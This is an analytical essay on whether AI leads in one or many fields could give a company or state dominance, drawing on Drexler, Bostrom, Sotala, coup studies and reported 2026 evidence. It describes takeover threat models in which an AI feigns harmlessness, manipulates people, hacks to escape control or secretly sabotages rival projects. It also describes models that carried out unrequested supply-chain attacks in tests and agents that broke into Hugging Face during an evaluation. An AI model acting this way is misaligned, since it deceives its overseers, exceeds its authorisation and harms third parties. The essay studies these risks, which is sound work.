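Even if every AI service is narrow, each field could end up with only one or two large providers. Training a system is expensive and copying it is cheap, so a provider's average cost falls as it gains customers. This alone would not give the same provider the lead in every field, unless the services share an expensive component.

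### Objections to the services view

According to Hanson, Drexler and all of his critics agreed that people can observe and control the connections between services more easily than what goes on inside the services. But the critics doubted that systems built around such connections would be competitive.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based his objection on the record of deep learning. In end-to-end training, developers train one system to go from raw input to final output, whereas in structured designs they build each stage separately. Shah wrote that end-to-end training had already beaten structured designs in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power. But once developers could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform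 the services at most tasks.

Drexler argued that end-to-end training fits the services view because it is a powerful way to build an individual service, while combining well-focused systems remains the best way to cover many tasks. Hanson added that even the best machine-learning systems have a good deal of internal structure and that larger ones will need more. These replies show that structure will not disappear, but a single company can design and own a highly structured system. Shah's objection therefore remains strong on the point that matters most for power, whether a broad system outperforms a set of narrow ones made by different suppliers. Performance tests are needed to settle that question.

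Shah also doubted that learning and competence would stay separate. A system with access to external memory may learn or plan while customers use it. Drexler could answer that developers can prevent this and that pooled learning is more efficient than individual learning. Developers may still allow both.

Another critic quoted by Hanson argued that many complex tasks do not divide into separable parts. Combining services for an unfamiliar job would require a broad understanding of the world, and requiring that people be able to follow every connection between services would make the result uncompetitive. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them. In Drexler's model, many high-level services can call on the same lower-level one, which partly answers the objection. A single language service, for instance, could support both a lawyer's assistant and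 a tutor. Each task would still have its own specialised service, but the owner of the shared service would have a role in many fields.

Peter McCluskey, who was only mildly persuaded by the report, worried that Drexler's approach could be slower than a single agent that pursued the whole goal. To cure cancer, for example, people would use AI to divide the problem into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought that these checks might delay a cure by hours or months. He had not found a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found this one "close enough to be unsettling". He also doubted that modular design matters as much in machine learning as in ordinary software.

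Drexler replies that most basic research does not act directly on the world, so people can monitor it from outside without slowing it down. In applications, he adds, human guidance is part of the work because it helps produce what the client wants. This is convincing when clients have time, but less so in a close contest. A month of checking would halve a two-month lead if the rival skipped the checks.

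### What changed after large language models

A few weeks after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. GPT-2's successors have made some of his expectations look dated. Drexler reconsidered the report in 2023 and acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services. In fact, one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

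Drexler concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can adapt a general model to a particular job with extra training or written instructions, and the adapted version may be cheaper and more reliable at that job. He still thought the world looked much like his picture, since people mostly used AI for particular tasks, and increasingly did so by combining models with other tools. He also kept arguing for structures of task-focused systems, which he called open agencies, over single powerful agents.

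He had argued in his report that combining broad abilities in one system would add needless complexity. He now considered that argument significantly weakened, though not defeated. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed and that developers would probably build them. But he expected the greatest danger to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

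The revision strongly affects who gains that power. If separate teams build a legal service, a medical service and a coding service from scratch, a lead in one is little evidence of a lead in the others. If all three are adaptations of the same general model, an improvement to that model may raise all of them at once. The model's owner can also change the price or withdraw access. Open-weight models make services less dependent on the owner, because anyone with suitable hardware can adapt them without the developer's continuing permission. Many specialised services could therefore exist alongside a few powerful model owners or many more independent providers.

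### Patchwork AGI

In a more recent version of the services view, AI agents hire or consult one another. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents that are not individually general, which it calls patchwork AGI. The paper cites Drexler as a precedent and argues that safety research has paid too little attention to this possibility.

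Their example is a financial report. One agent receives the assignment and has another find news and company filings. A third extracts figures from the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first agent writes the summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. The agents can be copies of the same model if they have different tools or surrounding software. That software often improves performance in one domain at the expense of others, which makes the agents more specialised.

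Tomašev and colleagues also cite the weaknesses of individual models. They noted that most could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, a limit that leading models have since passed by a wide margin. Such progress weakens their economic argument less, which is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They suggest that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the price of the best general model falls.

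Whether a business uses the specialists depends on transaction costs, which here include the costs of finding an agent, connecting to it and checking its work. This is Hanson's make-or-buy problem with AI agents in place of firms. Suppose a job costs $5 with a general model and $2 with a specialist. If transaction costs are $4, the specialist costs $6 in all, so the business will use the general model. If they fall to $1, the specialist costs $3 and is cheaper. But if the general model's price then drops to $2.50, the general model is cheaper again. A market of specialists can therefore last only if they undercut the general model by more than the transaction costs.

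Shared protocols, or common rules for exchanging requests and data, can reduce these costs. Tomašev and colleagues cite the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol as early examples. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and patchwork AGI will come later, if at all. If the cost falls almost to zero, adoption could happen faster than efforts to make the network safe. Patchwork AGI could also arrive suddenly, because a better coordinating program might combine skills that the agents already have.

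Observers might not notice at once, since there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring for tasks that groups of agents can routinely solve but their individual members cannot, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. People might be part of such a network, doing physical work or supplying rare expertise while the agents set the objectives.

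### Who controls the coordinating layer

Suppose ten companies each lead in a different field, and all of them get their customers through an eleventh company that sends each task to the most suitable supplier. The eleventh company leads in none of the ten fields, but it can see what customers want, decide which supplier gets the work, charge a fee and exclude a supplier altogether. If customers and suppliers have no other practical way to reach each other, it may be the most powerful of the eleven.

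A coordinator's power depends on how easily its suppliers can leave. An open protocol would let them deal with customers directly or join a rival coordinator, and Tomašev and colleagues think that patchwork AGI could emerge without any central coordinator. But an open protocol does not give rivals access to a dominant platform's customers or data, so they might still lack the records that show which agents are reliable.

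Safety measures could add to the operator's power. Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market in which every agent has a permanent identity, linked to a legal owner and listed in a central directory. The market would restrict what each agent may do, track its reputation, and automatically slow or stop dangerous activity. Agents that broke trust could lose their credentials and deposits. These measures would make it easier to trace harm and limit its spread, but they would also let whoever ran the market decide who could take part. The proposals also include taxes on excessive or dangerous accumulation of computing and power, and a balance between centralised and decentralised oversight.

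*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) mathematically models how a platform's design could shape such a population. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents who take opposite roles therefore average 4 points, compared with 2.5 when they choose independently in the game's mixed equilibrium. To coordinate, each agent uses a noisy signal of how its own past behaviour compares with its partner's.

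Stable roles emerge when the product of four factors exceeds one: how long agents' identities persist, how well agents process information, how clearly the platform transmits the signal, and how strong the shared rules for interpreting it are. If the product is 1.6, halving any factor lowers it to 0.8, and roles no longer sustain themselves. Depending on the rules, roles may appear one after another or all at once without warning. Puelma Touzel concludes that the platform's operator, by setting the signal and the available rules, decides in advance which paths to collective general intelligence remain open.

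In the model, an operator can have influence without owning the best agents. This is only a theory, however, and the agents' roles are choices in a simple game, which are much simpler than skills in biology or software. In the basic version, each agent carries its identity from one encounter to the next. Puelma Touzel also describes versions in which the platform keeps the record, which changes how much the operator controls. In a real market, a supplier that could take its reputation elsewhere would be in a stronger position than one whose record belonged to the platform.

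### Keeping AI specialised by choice

Drexler meant his model as both a forecast and a recommendation. He proposed that developers continue to build systems for defined tasks, test them before release and assemble larger systems from distinct parts. He thought guidelines could encourage this without slowing research, because it was already good engineering practice.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a more explicit limit, which is that developers should avoid building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He sees this combination as the main danger. A protein-prediction system can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous. A self-driving car can be autonomous and skilled, but only at a narrow task. A chatbot can be broad and knowledgeable while leaving decisions to its user.

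Limiting an AI system's autonomy makes it less likely to escape human control, but a company with the best general adviser could still lead in every field if its employees acted on the advice. Limiting generality does more to prevent a lead in one field from carrying over to others. Even then, one company could own all the leading systems unless governments also limited ownership or divided capabilities among organisations, as Drexler suggested they might.

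A rule that applied only to individual systems would also let a developer connect many permitted specialised systems through a coordinating program, creating something close to patchwork AGI. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover combinations of systems and the programs that direct them. Regulators would then need to inspect far more than finished models, and the inspecting body would itself gain considerable power.

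How hard the limit would be to maintain depends on whether Drexler or Shah is right. If specialised services can do everything a general agent can, at similar cost and speed, a company loses little by staying within the limit. If a general agent performs much better, any company or state that broke the agreement could get ahead in many fields at once, and the others would have a strong reason to break it too.

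## The view that a lead in one critical field is enough for dominance

Dominance may not require the strength in many fields that a general system or a large collection of services would give its owner. An actor with a very large lead in one field could win the others later, if leading in that field gave it the means to do so.

The best-known version of this idea is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six tasks that matter most for gaining power. Bostrom was writing about an AI that pursues its own goals, but a company or state that controlled such an AI could use the same abilities.

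### Six tasks that could win the others

*Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on the book, summarises how each ability would help an AI take control of the world:

| Task | What it would contribute |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own abilities |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing decisions and escaping human control |
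| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic production | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An AI that excelled at one of these tasks could use that skill to acquire the others. For example, an AI with strong skills in AI research might be able to build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with researchers creating an AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself, until it does most of the improving and perhaps gains all six abilities. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, and finally carries it out openly.

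A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with an extreme talent for manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. An AI that excelled at hacking or economic production could make a lot of money and buy similar help. One that excelled at technology research could also move into economic production, if it had some basic ability to do business.

Other people can block some of these routes. Another reader imagined an AI that only trades shares but earns trillions of dollars, which its owners spend on building a more general AI. Someone replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant. Wealth is useful only while other people honour contracts and accept payment, so the trader would have to turn its money into something more secure before governments reacted. A lead in weapons or hacking depends less on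 other people's consent.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain made humans far more powerful than other animals. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether an advanced AI might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

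A commenter in the reading group also questioned whether general intelligence made humans powerful. The decisive change might instead have been a more specific ability to store and communicate information. If so, human history is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument about general minds and better evidence that one critical ability can transform a contest.

### Superpowers and supercapabilities

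Bostrom noted that "at most one agent can possess a particular superpower at any given time", because a superpower has to exceed the combined abilities of the rest of the world.

This is a demanding standard. Suppose a company can do 40 units of AI research a month and each of its rivals can do 10. If it has ten rivals, the company is four times as productive as any of them but has no superpower, because together they can do 100 units. It can do twice as much as its rivals combined if there are only two. This comparison assumes that rivals can combine their efforts, which competing companies or states may be unable or unwilling to do.

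Drexler distinguished a superpower from a supercapability, an ability that is merely enormous by present standards. If ten states each had a system that could find in an hour the software flaws that would take today's best team a year to find, all ten would have a supercapability, but none would have a superpower, because the others could search just as quickly and repair their own software.

Drexler agreed that a lead in one critical task could be decisive. If automated research put one group far ahead, a strong enough advantage in hacking, strategy or production could let that group shape the world's future. But he objected to treating this as an automatic result of better technology. Advanced AI produces supercapabilities, but these amount to a superpower only if nobody else has a comparable ability. People can influence whether that happens, for example by building defences in advance.

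This distinction is reassuring only where states with equal abilities can defend themselves against one another. That may be true of finding software flaws, but states that can all design a dangerous pathogen may have no good defence, even though none of them has a superpower.

### Catastrophe without dominance

Kaj Sotala made a related point in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). He argued that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires, and that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were poor at everything else. He called these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he wrote that they could emerge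 at any point between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence.

How much ability an AI needs to pose a major risk depends on its surroundings. For example, how skilled it would have to be in biological warfare depends on how well the world can detect and treat disease. Even human intelligence can be enough, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

Sotala also thought that a decisive strategic advantage was too high a threshold. An attack that killed most of humanity and destroyed the attacker would leave nobody dominant, but it would still be a catastrophe. He therefore defined a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning a risk of serious global harm with at least ten million deaths. Such a disaster could also weaken the institutions that control other AI projects, making a second, worse failure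 more likely.

Competition could encourage an AI to act before it is ready. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing power now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will act first and end the contest. Waiting would give it only a 6% chance, so it does better to try now. Sotala imagined several AIs reasoning like this and doing catastrophic damage before people contained them. A government that expected to lose a brief lead in one field might make the same calculation.

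A lead in one field can therefore be very dangerous without being enough for dominance. Biological warfare is the clearest example, because an actor could use a pathogen to kill enormous numbers of people but not to govern the survivors. A lead is more likely to bring dominance in a field that helps an actor gain resources, improve its other abilities or command people. AI research, cyber operations and persuasion can each help with at least one of these, and there is relevant evidence from 2026 for all three.

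### AI research

A lead in AI research could help its holder improve every other ability. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its model Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

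Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. At any given time, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform.

The method leaves room for error. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude examined how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated they were. Because Anthropic used the same method each time, the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage, although a newer Claude might judge the same work differently.

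The index also measures how much AI participates in the work, not how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people have to check the results.

Human attention already limits the gain from AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study by Anthropic in which AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for instructions, decisions or approval. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents that never had to wait could in principle do up to five times as much in the same session, but only if they could manage without the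 guidance they were waiting for.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined the speed of progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

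The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its best guess, though very uncertain, was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

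Anthropic previously found no sustained twofold acceleration. The documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

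The twofold figure warrants caution because the benchmarks cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on harder research problems. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less established source, the acceleration falls to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

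Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals lack, which could sustain a lead.

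Whether the acceleration widens Anthropic's lead depends on what its rivals do. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another at the old rate of progress. If only the leader doubles its speed for a year, it makes two years of progress while its rival makes one, and its lead grows to fifteen months. If both double their speed, the gap is still three months of progress at the old rate, but the rival can now cover it in six weeks. OpenAI is also trying to automate research and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

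AI research would probably become a superpower only if its gains kept producing further gains. Suppose a company takes a year to double its research speed. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, the company can finish it in nine months, and progress continues to accelerate. If it requires 2.5 times as much, it takes fifteen months, and the acceleration begins to fade. METR has measured roughly one doubling, which is not enough to show which pattern will follow.

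The feedback loop exists at Anthropic, but it still depends on human researchers to direct it. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

That could change quickly. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi argues that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help, less than a year away. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

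It is risky to extrapolate from one doubling or to assume that the process will stall. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the useful evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. AI research remains the strongest candidate for a field in which a lead could produce leads in the others, though nobody has shown that any company's lead in it is large or lasting enough to do so.

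### Cyber operations

A lead in hacking could give an actor money, secrets and control of other people's computers. It could also help the actor catch up in AI research by letting it steal a rival's model. A stolen copy would only match the rival's system, so the thief would need another advantage to move ahead.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework, and it limited access to the model's full cyber abilities. The designation is a judgement about how dangerous the model could be, and it does not compare OpenAI's abilities with those of other companies or states.

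The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task by first compromising software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the rates reflect both the models' ability to carry them out and their tendency to do so.

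The increase is large, but a simulation can't show how long an attacker would keep its access once a real government or company began to fight back. Some evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. They did not gain lasting control. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them.

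A prepared defender can make the attacker's task harder. Drexler pointed out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of certain security properties, and he regarded these systems as impossible to hack. But a proof covers only the software and assumptions it describes. An attacker may still deceive an employee, steal a password or find a flaw in another program on the same machine. Most organisations also run a lot of older, unverified software.

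Defenders can use AI to find flaws too. Suppose an attacker and a defender discover the same flaw on the same day. If the attacker needs two days to exploit it and the defender needs ten to repair every machine, the attacker has eight days to act. If the defender had received the model a month earlier, it could have repaired the machines before the attacker found the flaw. The advantage depends on who gets access first and how quickly defenders can install repairs, as well as on the model's skill.

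To dominate a country through cyberattacks, an attacker would have to disrupt many separate systems at once, remain inside them while defenders disconnected and rebuilt them, and avoid or survive retaliation by other means. A very large cyber lead could still allow an attacker to cause a catastrophe in Sotala's sense, or give an army a brief opportunity to use its other weapons. The public evidence does not show that cyber ability alone would be decisive against a prepared state.

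### Persuasion

An actor that could persuade people much better than anyone else might gain their money, votes or obedience without attacking them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

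The donation result is especially useful because people had to do more than say they had changed their minds. But giving money to a cause is a much smaller step than abandoning a political party or helping someone seize power. People also tend to have strong political loyalties, and they hear from friends, journalists and opponents as well as whoever is trying to persuade them.

In persuasion, scale could matter more than skill. A thousand canvassers who each hold 20 conversations can reach 20,000 people a day. A company with enough computing power could hold millions of conversations a day and adapt each one to the listener. It would still need people to pay attention, which gives an advantage to companies whose assistants people already use and trust.

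If every party has an equally persuasive system, then in Drexler's terms each has a supercapability but none has a superpower. Their efforts may partly cancel out, although the public could end up more confused or divided. One party could gain much more if it alone had the best system or controlled the channels through which people get information.

Persuading a few important people could also be more valuable than persuading the public. Sotala imagined Google following an AI adviser that has made it richer and more influential. Because the advice has worked, the company makes increasingly questionable decisions, and code written by the adviser secretly sabotages other AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power while its staff still formally make the decisions. The scenario is speculative, but it shows how an AI that excels at strategy could gain power through an existing organisation's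 resources.

### Seizing power within a state

An actor can take over one country without being stronger than the rest of the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out orders, and a coup can fail if enough refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

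The three authors described several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace people in the armed forces and government with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve them, and that loyalty could persist when the army or other developers used the model. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons development, and use it to prepare a coup.

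In such a contest, a lead over foreign rivals may be unnecessary. Even if two countries had equally capable military AI, a leader in either one could still use it against the country's own courts, legislature and citizens. The relevant comparison is between the people who control the AI and the people who are supposed to restrain them. A company might also gain power this way without defeating an army, as Kokotajlo suggested when he imagined a company gaining control of a government.

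The argument depends on how much authority people have already given AI. A company with the most persuasive or strategically skilled model could not replace an army that still relied on human soldiers and commanders. A less capable model could be more dangerous if it already controlled drones, police records and military communications. Armed forces could reduce the risk by requiring several independent people to approve important orders, but a government that feared a faster enemy might be tempted to remove those checks.

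Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers design AI systems to refuse to assist with coups, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest abilities. Legislatures, courts and other overseers could then use comparable AI to examine the executive's actions. They would also need the legal authority to see its records and stop its orders, because AI would be of little use to a court if the army could ignore its rulings.

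## The view that leads in different fields will balance one another

A lead in one field brings dominance only if rivals have no adequate answer to it. Suppose one state has the best AI for cyber operations, another has the best AI for biology, and a third makes the chips both need. If each can hurt the others or withhold something they want, perhaps none can dominate.

Even some people who expect a single winner in AI accept that leads in ordinary technologies can balance one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. But he thinks the United States could fall behind in one or two technologies, such as hypersonic missiles or stealth, without losing the military balance. If different actors continue to lead in different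 fields of AI, each lead may be more like one in stealth than one in superintelligence.

Trade, mutual dependence and deterrence could each help keep such a balance. Trade gives rivals something to lose from a conflict, mutual dependence lets each cut off the other's supplies, and an actor that is behind in AI can deter others by threatening to respond with other weapons.

### Gains from trade

In the earlier example, once B had improved, A could produce nine units of software work or six of biology work a day, and B could produce three or ten. Suppose each at first divides its day equally between the two fields. If they specialise instead, and A exchanges three units of software work for four of biology, both end up with more of everything:

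| | Working alone | Specialising and trading |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4.5 software, 3 biology | 6 software, 4 biology |
| **B** | 1.5 software, 5 biology | 3 software, 6 biology |

Both companies would lose these gains in a conflict. It might also destroy the people, data and machines that made the other company worth trading with. The more their capabilities differ, the more they can gain from trade, so rivals that lead in different fields have a stronger reason to keep the peace than rivals with similar capabilities.

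However, rivals may care less about what they gain than about who gains more. If A spends its extra income on weapons, B may regret having traded. Trade has also failed to prevent major wars. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In addition, a customer may be able to copy an AI service through distillation, after which it no longer needs the seller. Trade therefore gives rivals more to lose from conflict but does not rule it out, and it protects a seller best when the buyer cannot copy the product.

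### Control of inputs that others need

Advanced chips are the clearest example of an input that is hard to copy. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes the supply chain in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. American companies such as NVIDIA design most advanced AI chips, but they rely on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and on equipment from the Dutch company ASML. A state could lead in AI models and still depend on several others for the hardware.

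The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a state with authority over a central point in a network, such as the system banks use to send payment messages, can monitor what passes through it or cut an enemy off. When two rivals each control such a point, either can retaliate. In 2025, while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips, China restricted exports of rare-earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Later that year the two governments agreed to suspend some of their measures.

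How well this works depends on how long each side could manage without the other. Suppose A has a year's stock of chips and would need five years to make its own, while B has six months' stock of minerals and would need two years to find another source. If they stop trading, A faces a four-year shortage and B an eighteen-month one. B could hold out more easily, so it would have the stronger bargaining position.

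Each side also has a reason to end its dependence on the other. Brundage expects China to produce more of the world's computing power over time, and warns that separate supply chains could reduce the incentive to negotiate. A balance based on inputs may therefore last only until new mines and factories are built. Building them is slow, though, and a state that replaces one input may still need others.

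Dependence can also make a supplier a target. RAND's *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) warns that Taiwan's position in the chip industry could create a bottleneck and sharpen competition. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, raises the opposite possibility, that China will be less willing to start a war while it needs chips from TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip manufacturer. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official, replies that dependence could discourage a war, but broader political factors will probably matter more.

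Most states depend on the leading AI powers much more than those powers depend on them. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Segal points out that a weaker state in a dispute over taxes or content moderation could lose access to data, computing power or models. If it supplies nothing essential to the stronger state, it has no comparable way to respond.

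### Nuclear deterrence

A state can use nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. He uses "AGI" loosely, so his argument covers everything from current models to superintelligence.

Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a state like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now invading it would be extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but it has failed to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

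He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. This can protect a state from conquest, but it also makes every serious crisis dangerous.

An AI leader could escape this situation if it could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of those its rival launched. Suppose the rival has five submarines and fifty mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 58% chance of destroying all 55 (0.99 to the power of 55). Raising the chance for each to 99.9% would increase this to 95%, which still leaves about a one in twenty chance of nuclear retaliation.

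The attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions, so it would have trouble knowing whether its figure was 99% or 99.9%. The defender could also add decoys, move its launchers at random or keep bombers in the air. Fearon draws on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find the weapons may be impossible for any computer.

A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, in which case the chances would no longer be independent. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed tables of random codes. He adds that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

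Missile defence has a similar problem. A defender would have to intercept missiles that change course unpredictably, along with large numbers of decoys. A state that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could use undersea drones or smuggle small bombs into enemy cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences.

Some breakthroughs could still weaken deterrence. Horowitz lists better ocean sensors, which could help locate submarines, among the advances powerful AI might produce. Fearon reports a suggestion to move missile submarines into large inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot reach them. But a state may need years to change its forces, while new software might improve an enemy's existing sensors within months.

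Fearon accepts that this period could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. The attacker would face delays too, since it would have to turn a new detection method into working sensors and weapons across entire oceans.

Nuclear deterrence also covers only some actors and some threats. Companies and most states have no nuclear weapons. A nuclear state might not risk destruction over a stolen model or a small piece of territory. Fearon expects AI to make it easier for individuals and armed groups to develop biological and chemical weapons. These actors may be much harder to deter than a state.

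States without nuclear weapons may have cheaper ways to respond. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that affordable drones and AI are helping smaller states and armed groups challenge stronger opponents. Scharre (2026) calls the conflict with Iran the United States' first experience of this kind of war. Drones could increase an attacker's losses, but they give a small state far less protection than a nuclear arsenal would.

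### Horowitz on general-purpose technology

A lead may also upset the balance only briefly, because rivals quickly copy the technology behind it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) makes this argument about narrow AI, which it compares to electricity and the combustion engine. Such general-purpose technologies have uses throughout the economy, so many companies have a commercial reason to develop them. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because businesses wanted to move goods, and no country could keep their military benefits to itself for long. By contrast, stealth technology has spread slowly because only armed forces want it.

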